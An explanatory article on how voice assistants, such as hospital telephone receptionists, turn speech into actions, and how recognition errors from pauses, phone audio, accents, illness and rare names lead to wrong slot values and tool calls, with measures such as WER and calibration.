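# Reliability of voice assistants: how speech errors become wrong actions, and how such systems are assured

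## How a voice assistant turns speech into an action

A voice assistant is a computer system that talks with a person and can act on their requests, such as by looking up a train time, booking a room or changing a hospital appointment. Many papers call this a "voice agent". In the 1990s, Danieli's *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* described DIALOGOS, a telephone system that gave out Italian railway times. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) studied a system that reserved meeting rooms on a university campus. In healthcare, Dora telephones patients for routine clinical follow-up. Twelve trusts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had commissioned it by the time *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) was written. GP surgeries in England now use AI receptionists to answer their telephones.

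Most voice assistants carry out the same steps in roughly the same order. They detect where the caller's speech ends, turn the speech into text, work out a request from the text, send a command to another computer system and speak a reply. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early error can affect all the later steps.

### One call, stage by stage

Suppose a patient with an appointment on 13 November rings the hospital. A voice assistant answers, takes her name and date of birth, and asks how it can help. She replies, "Please don't cancel my appointment, just move it from the thirteenth to the thirtieth."

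*Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a tutorial from the software company Salesforce, is a good guide to what happens next. In it, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a working assistant piece by piece, with a hospital receptionist as their example.

The assistant first has to decide when the patient has finished speaking. A small program called a voice activity detector labels each 32-millisecond slice of sound as speech or silence. In the tutorial's design, the assistant treats 700 milliseconds of silence as the end of her turn and starts processing what she said. This rule is crude, so if the patient pauses for a second after "appointment" to look at her diary, the assistant treats the first half of her sentence as the whole. Newer detectors also use the meaning of the words to judge whether a sentence is complete.

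Speech recognition (often called ASR, for automatic speech recognition) then turns the audio into a text transcript. It starts while the patient is still talking. The audio arrives 20 milliseconds at a time, and the recogniser returns provisional text, which it revises as more audio comes in, and then a final version. In this design, only the final version is passed to the next stage. If the recogniser gets everything right, that version contains the patient's fourteen words in order, but not the stress she put on "thirtieth" or the noise of the bus behind her.

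The system next turns the words into a request. The classic method uses a *frame*, which is in effect a form with blanks. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces frames to a travel-planning system of 1977. The *intent* is what the caller wants done, and it determines which form applies. The *slots* are the blanks, which hold the details the action needs. Given "Wake me tomorrow at 6", a system extracts the intent to set an alarm and one time slot, and converts "tomorrow at 6" into a full date and hour. The patient's sentence yields the intent to move an appointment, an old date of 13 November and a new date of 30 November. She didn't say the month, so the software has to supply it.

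Many current assistants have no separate form-filling program. Instead, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, receives the transcript and a list of the commands it may issue. In one step, it picks a command and fills in the blanks, which serve as the slots.

Callers often spread a request over several turns, so the assistant needs a running record, called the *dialogue state*, of the intent and slot values gathered so far. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a caller who asks for a cheap restaurant and in the next turn for Thai food downtown. After the second turn, the state must still include "cheap". For the patient, it includes the name and date of birth she gave earlier. In the tutorial, the stored conversation serves as the dialogue state, and the language model processes it again at each turn. A wrong word in an early transcript therefore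 remains in the model's input on later turns.

The assistant can now act by issuing a *tool call*, a structured command to another system, here the hospital's booking database. Software around the language model runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and returns control to the model, which either issues another command or writes a reply. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point where what the system has provisionally heard becomes stored data, a plan or an executable request. A correction from the patient takes very little effort before that boundary, but afterwards a person or system may have to undo an action. The survey also distinguishes between choosing a command, running it, and checking that the outside world changed as intended. If the model chooses the right command but the booking database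 rejects it, the patient will still hear "that's done" unless a designer has made the reply depend on the result.

Finally, the model writes the reply: "Your appointment is now on Monday the thirtieth of November." A buffer collects the words until a sentence is complete, using rules to avoid treating the full stop in "Dr." or a decimal point as the end of a sentence. It then passes the sentence to speech synthesis, also called text-to-speech (TTS), which produces the audio the patient hears.

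All this has to happen fast enough to feel like conversation. Qiu and colleagues put the delay at about 1.6 seconds if each stage waits for the last one to finish. When the stages overlap, they report 755 milliseconds to the first sound of the reply. That is exactly the sum of the times they list for the language model's first output, sentence detection and synthesis, so it seems to leave out recognition and the 700 milliseconds of silence, and a caller would wait longer. That wait gives designers a reason to shorten the silence threshold, but doing so cuts more people off.

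### Three ways to build it

A *cascade* is an assistant made of separate recognition, language-model and synthesis stages that pass text to one another. In Dora, for example, Kaas and colleagues describe commercial services that transcribe the patient's audio, custom software that extracts the intent and details, a conversation model that produces the response, and another commercial service that speaks it. A major advantage of a cascade is that engineers can read the text passed between stages and see where a call went wrong. The disadvantages Xu and colleagues list are accumulated delay, errors that spread from stage to stage, and the loss of tone and overlapping speech when sound becomes text.

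A *speech-to-speech model* takes in audio and produces audio, with no separate transcript stage. Some of these models work directly on units of sound. Qiu and colleagues count a larger group in which developers have added a speech encoder and decoder to a text model and trained the parts together, so the reasoning still happens in text. In both cases, the booking database needs a written command. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) notes in its definitions that a speech-to-speech system may produce text alongside its audio to make tool calls. The command can still contain a wrong date, and there is no intermediate transcript to show how it got there.

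In a *hybrid* design, an audio-understanding model takes in the sound directly and writes a text reply, which a separate synthesis stage speaks. *FireRedChat* (2025) calls this design "semi-cascade" and justifies it on the grounds that the model can still use acoustic evidence that a cascade discards after recognition. The reply exists as text before anyone hears it, so software can check it.

Qiu and colleagues' claim that all production voice agents are cascades seems too strong, because Bogavelli and colleagues tested commercial speech-to-speech models from OpenAI and Google in the same year, alongside seven cascades and two hybrids. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) also examines whether the newer designs make fewer mistakes, a question that a later section discusses.

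### What one wrong word can do

Here is the patient's request in a cascade, first handled correctly and then with one word wrong in the transcript. The command names are illustrative.

| | Transcript | Intent and slots | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | please don't cancel my appointment just move it from the thirteenth to the thirtieth | move; old date 13 Nov, new date 30 Nov | `move_appointment(from=13 Nov, to=30 Nov)` |
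| Negation lost | please cancel my appointment just move it from the thirteenth to the thirtieth | cancel; date 13 Nov | `cancel_appointment(date=13 Nov)` |
| Date misheard | please don't cancel my appointment just move it from the thirteenth to the thirteenth | move; old date 13 Nov, new date 13 Nov | `move_appointment(from=13 Nov, to=13 Nov)` |

The assistant may still catch either error. With "don't" missing, the second half of the sentence contradicts the first, so a good language model may work out what the patient meant or ask her. But if the silence detector has already cut her off after "appointment", the model receives only "please cancel my appointment", which is an ordinary request. A simple rule could catch the misheard date, because nobody asks to move an appointment to the day it is already on. The rule would not catch the error if she had said only "can you move it to the thirtieth".

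The damage also depends on which commands the assistant has. The hospital receptionist in the tutorial has five tools, including `schedule_appointment` and `cancel_appointment`, but none for moving a booking. To move one, it would have to book the new date and cancel the old one. If both dates are transcribed as "thirteenth", those two steps could leave the patient with no appointment.

The standard measure of recognition quality barely registers any of this. *Word error rate* (WER) compares the transcript with what the person really said:

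WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

The patient spoke fourteen words, counting "don't" as one. The transcript without "don't" has one deletion, and the transcript with the wrong date has one substitution. Both score 1 ÷ 14, or about 7%. That is a respectable result for telephone speech. In another chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, give rough figures from around 2023–4 of 5.8% for calls between strangers and 11% for calls between relatives. (WER can exceed 100%, since a recogniser may insert words that nobody spoke.)

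Another transcript might read "please don't cancel the appointment just move it from thirteenth to the thirtieth", with "the" in place of "my" and another "the" missing. Its WER is 2 ÷ 14, about 14%, twice that of the previous example, yet the booking is correct. WER gives every word the same weight. Jurafsky and Martin remark that a measure that gave more weight to "Tuesday" than to "a" would be better, but that researchers have found it hard to agree on one that suits every use. Bogavelli and colleagues make the same criticism about confirmation codes, where one wrong character barely changes the WER but makes the code useless.

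Measures taken later in the chain are closer to what the patient cares about. The *slot error rate* is the number of wrong, missing or extra slots divided by the number there should have been. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Make an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104", a system gets the person and the room right but takes the time as 11:30, so one slot in three is wrong. The patient's misheard date makes one slot in two wrong. The *task error rate* is the share of tasks that end wrongly, which is 100% for her single call. The same error therefore counts as 7%, 50% or 100%, depending on where in the chain it is measured.

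### A wrong answer and no answer

Both errors in the table are *misunderstandings*, in which the system treats a wrong interpretation as correct and continues. In a *non-understanding*, the system reaches no interpretation, so the software can detect the failure immediately. Bohus and Rudnicky use these terms for the distinction, which is an old one in the field.

Danieli gives real cases of both from the railway system. When line noise drowned out one caller's words, the system said it had not understood and asked again. When another caller asked for Roma, the recogniser produced "Arona", another Italian town. The system replied "To Arona" and went straight on to ask where she was leaving from. She noticed the error and repeated that she was going to Roma. Danieli judges non-understandings less troublesome, and these cases show why. The software could detect the noisy turn by itself, but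 only the caller could detect the wrong town, and only because the system had said its name.

Misunderstandings and non-understandings were both common in early systems. In the room-booking study, 46 people made 449 calls to a system whose recogniser got about a quarter of the words wrong. Bohus and Rudnicky classed 13.5% of the callers' turns as misunderstandings and 17.0% as non-understandings. Recognisers have improved much since then, so these rates are out of date. The balance between the two kinds of error may also have shifted. The old system accepted "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but had no rule for "erase reservation", so it could not interpret that phrase. A language model would handle "erase" easily. It can also find a plausible reading of a garbled transcript, where the older system would have had to ask again.

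### Reliability and safety

*Reliability* is how often the assistant does what the caller wanted, and *safety* concerns what happens when it doesn't. Two assistants might each fail on 50 calls in 1,000. The first passes all 50 callers to a receptionist, while the second makes 50 wrong bookings and tells the callers that nothing went wrong. Both have a success rate of 95%, which doesn't show that the second is less safe.

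In a study of follow-up after cataract surgery, researchers compared Dora's recommendations with those of an eye specialist who had not seen them. Kaas and colleagues, citing the results before publication, report a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%. This means Dora missed about 6 of every 100 patients with a problem that needed attention, and flagged about 14 of every 100 without one. An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed problems, which may leave patients untreated, from false alarms, which waste clinicians' time.

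Harm can also occur without a wrong action, when a person can't get through. If the assistant keeps asking a caller to repeat herself, she may hang up before anyone hears about an urgent problem. Transferring her to staff helps only if someone answers. The same concern applies when the system places the call. In a review of 1,015 consecutive Dora calls, 742 patients answered and completed the conversation. The safety of the other 273 depended on what the hospital did next.

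## How speech recognition mishears a caller

The two errors in the patient's transcript, a missing "don't" and "thirteenth" for "thirtieth", can have different causes. The recogniser may receive only part of her sentence, or it may receive the whole sentence over a telephone line that removes some of the sound. It may also receive clear audio and still output a more common word than the one she used. Some recognisers also produce text when nobody is speaking.

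### Pauses in mid-sentence

*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) tested fixed silence limits on recorded Turkish speech, where the median pause inside a speaker's turn lasted 0.5 seconds. An assistant had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to keep from speaking during more than one pause in ten, about twice the 0.7 seconds in Qiu and colleagues' hospital design. Using a language model to judge whether the words sounded complete shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second.

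*Voice-Light* (2026) set three targets for an end-of-turn detector. It should cut into at most 5% of mid-turn pauses, spot at least 70% of finished turns before a timeout, and decide within 800 milliseconds in 95% of cases. None of the detectors in its comparison met all three. The version its developers deployed cut into only 5 of 134 pauses, though with so few pauses the true rate could easily be twice as high. It also needed up to 2 seconds to decide in 95% of cases. Speech-to-speech models also interrupt users. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test with hesitant speakers, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime interrupted 13.5% of the time and Ultravox 47.9%.

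When audio is cut off, a recogniser usually loses words, but it can also add them. Recognisers learn mostly from complete sentences, so they may supply a likely ending when the audio stops early. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers, all from 2025 or earlier, on recordings deliberately cut short. One recogniser turned the fragment "so Putin took the" into a complete sentence about how he had sized up the West. On the English fragments, WER ranged from 10.6% to 38.1%, and a separate measure of invented content from 6% to 12%. If the patient's audio stopped after "move it to the", a recogniser could in principle supply a date.

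### What the telephone line removes

A conventional telephone call carries sound between about 300 and 3,400 hertz (vibrations per second), although the human voice extends well above 10,000. The equipment measures the sound 8,000 times a second, which is too slow to represent anything above 4,000 hertz. Vowels survive well because most of their energy is at lower frequencies. An "s" has much of its energy at higher frequencies, and without them it resembles an "f". *Extension spectrale d'un signal de parole* (2016), a French study of telephone bandwidth, notes that listeners separate "s", "f" and "sh" mainly by these high frequencies.

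Mistaking "s" for "f" does little harm in "seven", since "feven" isn't a word. It matters much more when a caller spells a surname, because the letter names "eff" and "ess" share a vowel and differ only in the hiss. *Advancing Hearing Assessment* (2025) used a recogniser to simulate age-related hearing loss, which also weakens high frequencies. The most common type of substitution replaced sounds in the group that includes "s" with sounds in the group that includes "f". Some newer calls carry frequencies up to 7,000 hertz, but only if every part of the connection supports it.

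At the bank NatWest, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues recorded 90 people asking 2,919 scripted questions about their money, then degraded the recordings in various ways (*Mind the Accent Gap*, 2026). Average WER rose from 6.0% on the clean recordings to 12.9% with simulated telephone sound and 20.0% with other voices in the background. When a patient calls from a bus, the other passengers' voices may therefore cause more errors than the phone line.

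Tay and colleagues found that telephone audio harms some recognisers much more than others. When they converted clearly read English to a standard landline format, average WER rose from 4.1% to 10.4%. Most of that rise must come from five of the seven recognisers, because Nova 2, a commercial recogniser, went only from 6.0% to 6.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't get worse at all. Spontaneous English conversation already had an average WER of 19.9%, and the landline format raised it only to 20.5%, so speaking casually instead of reading aloud added far more errors than the format did.

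A real call combines all of these difficulties. *Responsible ASR* (Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers on 21 hours of customer-service calls in Indian-accented English, with 657 customers and 285 agents. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 28.7% and Google's telephone recogniser 27.2%. Both did worse on the customers than on the agents, which the researchers attributed mainly to background noise, since agents work in offices. Further training on 50 hours of the company's calls cut the WER of an open Nvidia recogniser from 29.5% to 15.2%. The study can't separate the effect of the phone line from those of accent, noise and casual speech, but calls to a hospital would have the same mixture.

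Results on clean audio are also a poor guide to which recogniser to buy for telephone calls. In *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), one recogniser's word error rate on Amharic speech rose from 31.6% on clean audio to 84.3% on telephone audio, while another's rose from 40.6% to 49.3%.

### Numbers, names and medicines

"Sixty" and "sixteen" start with the same syllable. They differ in stress and in a quiet final "n", and noise can easily hide either difference. In Haq and colleagues' recordings, the recognisers got numbers of days right 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the number, but repeatedly turned "sixty" into "sixteen" or "six". "Thirtieth" and "thirteenth" are similar. Either word in a pair fits the sentence, so the recogniser can't use the surrounding words to tell which one the caller said.

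Recognisers still get numbers right more often than some other details. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 recognisers on 300 workplace recordings by 85 speakers, and counted a value as correct only if software could recover it exactly. Across all the recognisers, 93.7% of numbers, dates, times and amounts were correct. For the typical recogniser, only 63.1% of email addresses and 55.0% of postal addresses were. Each recording held about five such values, and even the best recognisers got at least one wrong in 31.3% of recordings. The recogniser with the lowest WER, 4.3%, ranked only twelfth at recovering values. The speakers dictated carefully and not over a telephone, so recognisers would probably do worse on real calls. The company Besimple AI funded the study, but it tested other firms' products and published the recordings.

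Asking callers to spell their names doesn't always work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined conversations with telecoms and retail assistants and found cases where the system still couldn't get a customer's name right after the customer spelled it out as asked.

Rare names have a further problem, which comes from how recognition works. A recogniser weighs how well each candidate fits the sound against how likely those words are in the first place. Older recognisers calculated the two separately and multiplied them:

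P(words given sound) ∝ P(sound given words) × P(words)

A speech recogniser chooses between candidate words by combining how well each fits the sound with how common it is in the training text. Newer recognisers learn both in a single network, but they still favour common words. Suppose a caller asks for Dr Fisker, and the sound fits "Fisker" three times as well as "Fisher". If "Fisher" is 100 times as common in the training text, the recogniser still favours it by about 33 to 1. Bad audio makes this worse, because the sound then distinguishes less clearly between the candidates and the result depends more on word frequency.

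Speech recognisers can mishear a name that callers use often if it is rare in the training data. Haq and colleagues found that recognisers trained largely on American speech got the name of one common British retailer right in 56.3% of 2,703 utterances. They left the name out in 24.4% and produced 197 different versions of it. In one case, "How much have I spent at Tesco" was transcribed as "Hi Monte Santesco". In Tay and colleagues' tests, the name of the Turkish city of Gaziantep was transcribed as "Geyve Tepe".

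Medicine names are often rare words, and mishearing one can have serious consequences. Swapping one drug for another barely changes ordinary WER, so *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) proposes a version that counts errors only in a fixed list of 19,373 medical terms. Errors in units matter too. Baumgartner and colleagues' scoring rules treat "500 micrograms" in place of "500 mg" as a failure, and in a prescription it would be a thousandfold error. Independent error rates for medicine names spoken over the telephone are hard to find, so a hospital would have to measure its own. Most of these tests gave the recognisers no hints, but many recognisers accept a list of expected words. A hospital has the advantage that it can supply the names of its doctors, clinics and commonly prescribed medicines.

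### Words nobody spoke

Speech recognisers can invent words that nobody said, a problem that became widely known through Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper writes a transcript one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the sound and the text it has already written. When there is no speech, it can continue with plausible text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises the early evidence. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, and judged roughly 38% of those cases potentially harmful or misleading. Long pauses made unsupported content more likely.

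*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested the problem more directly by giving Whisper large-v3 recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. The model produced text for 40.3% of them, often repeated acknowledgements, filler words or phrases typical of subtitles. This rate isn't comparable with the much lower one Koenecke and colleagues found, because they used recordings of people talking.

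Tay and colleagues' experiment with gaps shows that recognisers other than Whisper are affected too. They inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each under half a second, between stretches of speech. The seven recognisers' average WER rose from 19.9% to 87.6% for conversational English, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% for read English. People who listened to samples from the whole set of tests got only 4.7% of the words wrong, so the speech was generally clear enough to understand.

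Very short replies cause similar trouble, which is a problem for assistants that ask yes-or-no questions. On English clips of fewer than six words, the seven recognisers' WERs ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%. Given a clip containing only "Yeah", one recogniser output an apology for being unable to listen to audio files. A downstream program could easily reject that output. But another recogniser turned "no I can" into "no I can't", and nothing in that text would show the program that it was wrong.

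Engineers can suppress some of the words that a recogniser inserts when nobody is speaking. Whisper has a setting that skips long silences, and *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) used it when transcribing an archive of literary recordings. In the main trial, inserted words came to only 1.3% of the words spoken, and no text appeared after the end of the audio. A voice activity detector placed before the recogniser can have a similar effect. Neither method is certain to remove background noise, such as a television or a passing bus.

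### What a single transcript leaves out

While it works, a recogniser considers many possible transcripts. A common method, *beam search*, keeps several partial transcripts at once, extends each of them and discards the weakest at every step. It can therefore finish with a ranked list. For the end of the patient's sentence, the list might look like this, with made-up scores:

| Rank | Transcript | Score |
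|---|---|---|
| 1 | move it from the thirteenth to the thirteenth | 0.46 |
| 2 | move it from the thirteenth to the thirtieth | 0.43 |
| 3 | move it from the thirtieth to the thirteenth | 0.06 |

In a typical cascade, only the first line reaches the language model. The model doesn't receive the second line, which is correct, or any indication that the new date had close to even odds of being right while the old one was fairly secure. A rule that rejects a move to the same day could catch the error, but the software would need the whole list to correct the date. The list doesn't help if the recognizer discarded the right word early, as it might a rare surname, or if the alternatives differ only in words like "a" and "the".

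Recognisers can also attach a *confidence score* to each word, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the word is to be correct. The score is *calibrated* if it matches reality, so that 90% of the words with a confidence of 0.9 are right. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) sets out the usual check, which is to group words by confidence and compare each group's average score with the share that were correct. Suppose a hospital does this for 100 dates:

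| Confidence | Dates | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of dates in each group: (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.08. The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap, 0.20. This recogniser is overconfident, so a designer who accepted every date scored at 0.95 would expect 4 wrong dates out of 80 but get 8.

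If designers use confidence to decide when to ask the caller, they need scores that are well calibrated and also lower for wrong words than for right ones. A recogniser that got 80 of 100 dates right and gave every date a score of 0.80 would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores wouldn't show which 20 dates to check.

A confidence score that is well calibrated on one kind of speech may be poorly calibrated on another. *Leveraging Beam Search Information* plots its example from LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly read audiobooks, which sound very different from a patient calling on a mobile phone. Even on hospital calls, a score that is right on average can be too high for callers with one accent and too low for everyone else.

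### Which callers recognisers mishear most

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy comes from a 2020 test of five commercial recognisers by Koenecke and colleagues. They found an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as *TRIDENT* (2025) reports. Recognisers have improved a lot since then, and the gaps between groups may have narrowed too.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight collections of recordings, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight collections, and in one of those the newest recogniser was back at the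 historical average. New releases sometimes made things much worse, in one case by 65 points for a single accent. Developers might not notice, because only 12 of the 61 benchmark tests they reported took any account of accent.

These gaps are for the worst-served accent in each collection, not for a typical second-language speaker. Tay and colleagues tested the seven recognisers on 1,000 English clips with a mixture of accents, including Canadian, Australian and German, and found WERs of only 2.2% to 6.8%. A recogniser can do well on accented speech overall and still fail badly for callers from particular places, so a hospital needs to know whether its callers include people from those places.

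Part of the reason seems to be how recognisers represent speech internally. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that they keep second-language speech apart from first-language speech instead of mapping both to a common form. Hesitation also contributes. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites earlier findings that learners use fillers such as "um" at more than twice the rate of native speakers, and that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words.

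Haq and colleagues' results for British accents are mostly reassuring, with one large exception. The table gives WERs for Qwen3-ASR run in two ways, averaged over clean and degraded recordings.

| | Southern English | Scottish | Other British | Non-British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording at once | 11.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| In one-second chunks | 12.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 12.8% |

The model was about equally accurate for all four groups when it had the whole recording. An assistant on a live call can't wait that long, and when the researchers fed in the audio a second at a time, the error rate for Scottish speakers nearly doubled. There were only about 23 Scottish speakers, all reading scripted questions, and no other recogniser showed such a jump. Still, a fairness test on complete recordings would have missed it. The "other British" group combined Welsh, Northern Irish and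 several English regional accents, so similar problems with one accent might not show up in the group's average. This group had the lowest share of completed requests of the four under most conditions.

Age alone appears to cause few errors, at least in English. Tay and colleagues tested seven recognisers on 300 clips of speakers over 50 and found WERs of 0.2% to 2.9%. However, a healthy 55-year-old reading aloud is very different from a frail patient of 88. *WildElder* (2025) found that errors in Chinese recordings stayed fairly level between the ages of 70 and 85, then rose markedly. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) found that general multilingual models were better at recognising older people's speech than models specially trained on older Dutch speakers.

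Illness often predicts recognition errors better than age does. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that Whisper was less accurate for older adults with dementia, and linked the errors to quieter and less steady voices. People with cognitive impairment also pause more often, so a short silence limit is more likely to cut them off.

A stroke can cause *dysarthria*, in which weak or poorly coordinated speech muscles make the right words unclear. It can also cause *aphasia*, which is difficulty with language itself, including finding and forming words. For dysarthria of various causes, *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports from earlier studies that WER often exceeds 30% in moderate cases and 60% in severe ones. For aphasia, *AphaVoice* (2026) cites WERs of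 20% to 60%, with a mean of 38%, while the best of five Whisper models in *AS-ASR* (2025) had a WER of 62.2%.

Some of those errors would not harm a booking. When *AphaVoice* generated artificial aphasic speech and transcribed it, 43% to 49% of the errors were missing words, including "uh" and "um". Other errors would matter, such as "depots" for "departs". Accuracy also varies widely between patients. In a small pilot with stroke patients, *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* found that the recogniser recognised one patient's speech more accurately than most untrained listeners did, but another's sentences less accurately than any of them.

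Parkinson's disease often makes the voice quiet and monotonous, but the measured effect on recognition can be modest. In *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease*, WER was below 15% both for people with Parkinson's and for healthy controls, but 37.9% for people with multiple system atrophy, a related disease with more severe dysarthria. The severity of a patient's speech problem is therefore a better guide than the diagnosis to how well an assistant will recognize their speech.

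*What Counts as an Error?* (2026) reports from earlier work that recognition failures also increase with the severity of a stammer. Error rates for stammered speech are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what the correct transcript is. If a caller says "and I got, I, I got it", a speech therapist may want every repetition transcribed, while a booking system needs only "and I got it". A recogniser can therefore score well on one standard and badly on the other. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 70 people, including adults who stammer and speech therapists, and found that research priorities often differed from what they needed. One such need, which arises before transcription, is for a telephone assistant to wait when a stammer blocks a word in silence. If the block outlasts the silence limit, the assistant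 starts to reply before the caller has got the word out.

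## How a misheard word becomes a wrong slot value or a wrong action

In a cascade, the language model receives only the transcript, not the caller's voice. Some recognition errors don't change the command it issues, but others change a detail, such as a date, or the action itself.

### From transcript to tool call

To produce a tool call, the model has to decide whether to issue a command, which command to issue, which of its slots to fill, and what to put in them. An error in the transcript can make any of these decisions wrong. If the transcript omits "from the thirteenth", the slot for the old date stays empty. If it omits "don't", the model may pick the wrong command. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, a 2026 study of spoken commands in loud noise, gives the example of "Heat down", which Whisper transcribed as "Feet down". The language model then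 got both the object and the action wrong.

A garbled request can also produce a command when the assistant should have asked a question or done nothing. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic speech to test whether models that take in audio directly can tell when a command is needed. Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the requests that needed a command, but only 43.9% of those that didn't. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%.

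The correct slot value may be a word the caller never said. For *SpokenWOZ*, Si, Ma and colleagues (2023) recorded people making travel bookings by telephone. One caller says that today is Friday and they will arrive tomorrow, so the booking day is Saturday. Another wants a table for "me, my parents and my grandparents", which makes five people. If the recogniser misheard "Friday", the booking would be for the wrong day, even though that day would not appear in the transcript.

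Even a perfect transcript can lead to a wrong value. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) includes a test in which a haulier says he was thinking of eighteen thousand, then corrects himself to eighteen thousand five hundred. The transcript contains both amounts, and the assistant has to use the later one.

### Errors that do no harm

Many recognition errors don't change the command, because it doesn't depend on the affected words. Others are corrected because the slot accepts only a few values. If a restaurant's price range must be cheap, moderate or expensive, a model can easily match "cheep" to "cheap".

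Druart, Jacqmin and colleagues (2023), in *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn*, measured how much this helps. They used a spoken version of MultiWOZ, a large collection of written conversations about trains, hotels and restaurants, and compared the slot values a system produced from the true words with those it produced from Whisper's transcripts. For slots with a fixed list of values, precision (the share of the system's values that were right) fell by about 1%. It fell by about 10% for times and 18% for slots that could hold any name or place. Most of the damage was to the values, as the system's accuracy at working out which slots the caller had mentioned fell only from 65.7% to 63.2%.

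Checking a slot value against a fixed list catches a misheard word only if the wrong word isn't also on the list. "Thirteenth" and "thirtieth" are both valid dates, so a calendar can't reject either. Similarly, if a hospital has a Dr Fisher and a Dr Fisker, checking names against the staff list won't catch one being misheard as the other.

The model can also use its general knowledge to correct a value. In Druart and colleagues' tests, it changed "huntington" to "huntingdon", the English town the caller wanted, but it also changed the correct "boney to boyd" to "boisey to boise". It corrected only values that the recogniser had got nearly right, and left many of those wrong.

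Misheard digits can be easier to recover. In Si and colleagues' recordings, a caller reads out a long identity number a few digits at a time and corrects one group by saying "seven five two four", which the recogniser wrote as "7 5 to 4". Software that expects four digits there can safely read "to" as 2. If the recogniser had written "7 5 3 4", the software would have had no sign of an error, because it would have received the four digits it expected.

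### Which words do the damage

*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) measured how much harm different kinds of word error cause. Its test, SpeechEvalX, used 594 spoken English requests, half from each of two existing collections. Of these, 540 called for a single command and 54 for none. The researchers gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, either the true transcript or the output of one of three speech recognisers. They counted a command as correct only if the tool and all its details were right.

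| Transcript | WER | Correct decisions and commands |
|---|---|---|
| True words | – | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% |

The model got 105 requests wrong even when given a correct transcript. Recognition errors added another 44 to 62 failures, so better recognition alone would have prevented fewer than half of all failures.

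Wang and colleagues then edited true transcripts one word at a time, using hand-picked rules, to find out which words mattered. In "Set the temperature to 22", changing "the" to "a" adds as much to WER as changing "22" to "32", because each is a single substitution, but only the second changes the command. They made seven kinds of edit to the same 210 requests, matching the type of edit as well as the number of words. They sorted words by their role in the task, so "number" includes dates, times and reference numbers, and "intent word" means one that tells the system what the caller wants done.

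| Role of the changed word | Calls harmed | Calls rescued | Net loss, in points (95% interval) | Recogniser's own errors followed by a wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 (20.0 to 31.9) | 20 of 42 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 (16.7 to 27.6) | 35 of 104 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 40 | 4 | 17.1 (12.4 to 22.4) | 37 of 128 |
| Intent word | 30 | 4 | 12.4 (8.1 to 17.1) | 23 of 87 |
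| Other slot value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 (5.7 to 13.8) | 29 of 159 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 (0.5 to 5.7) | 19 of 201 |
| Other word with no role in the task | 5 | 2 | 1.4 (−0.5 to 3.8) | 17 of 236 |

A call is "rescued" if the model got it wrong with the true words but right with the altered ones. The net loss is the number of harmed calls minus the number of rescued calls, divided by 210.

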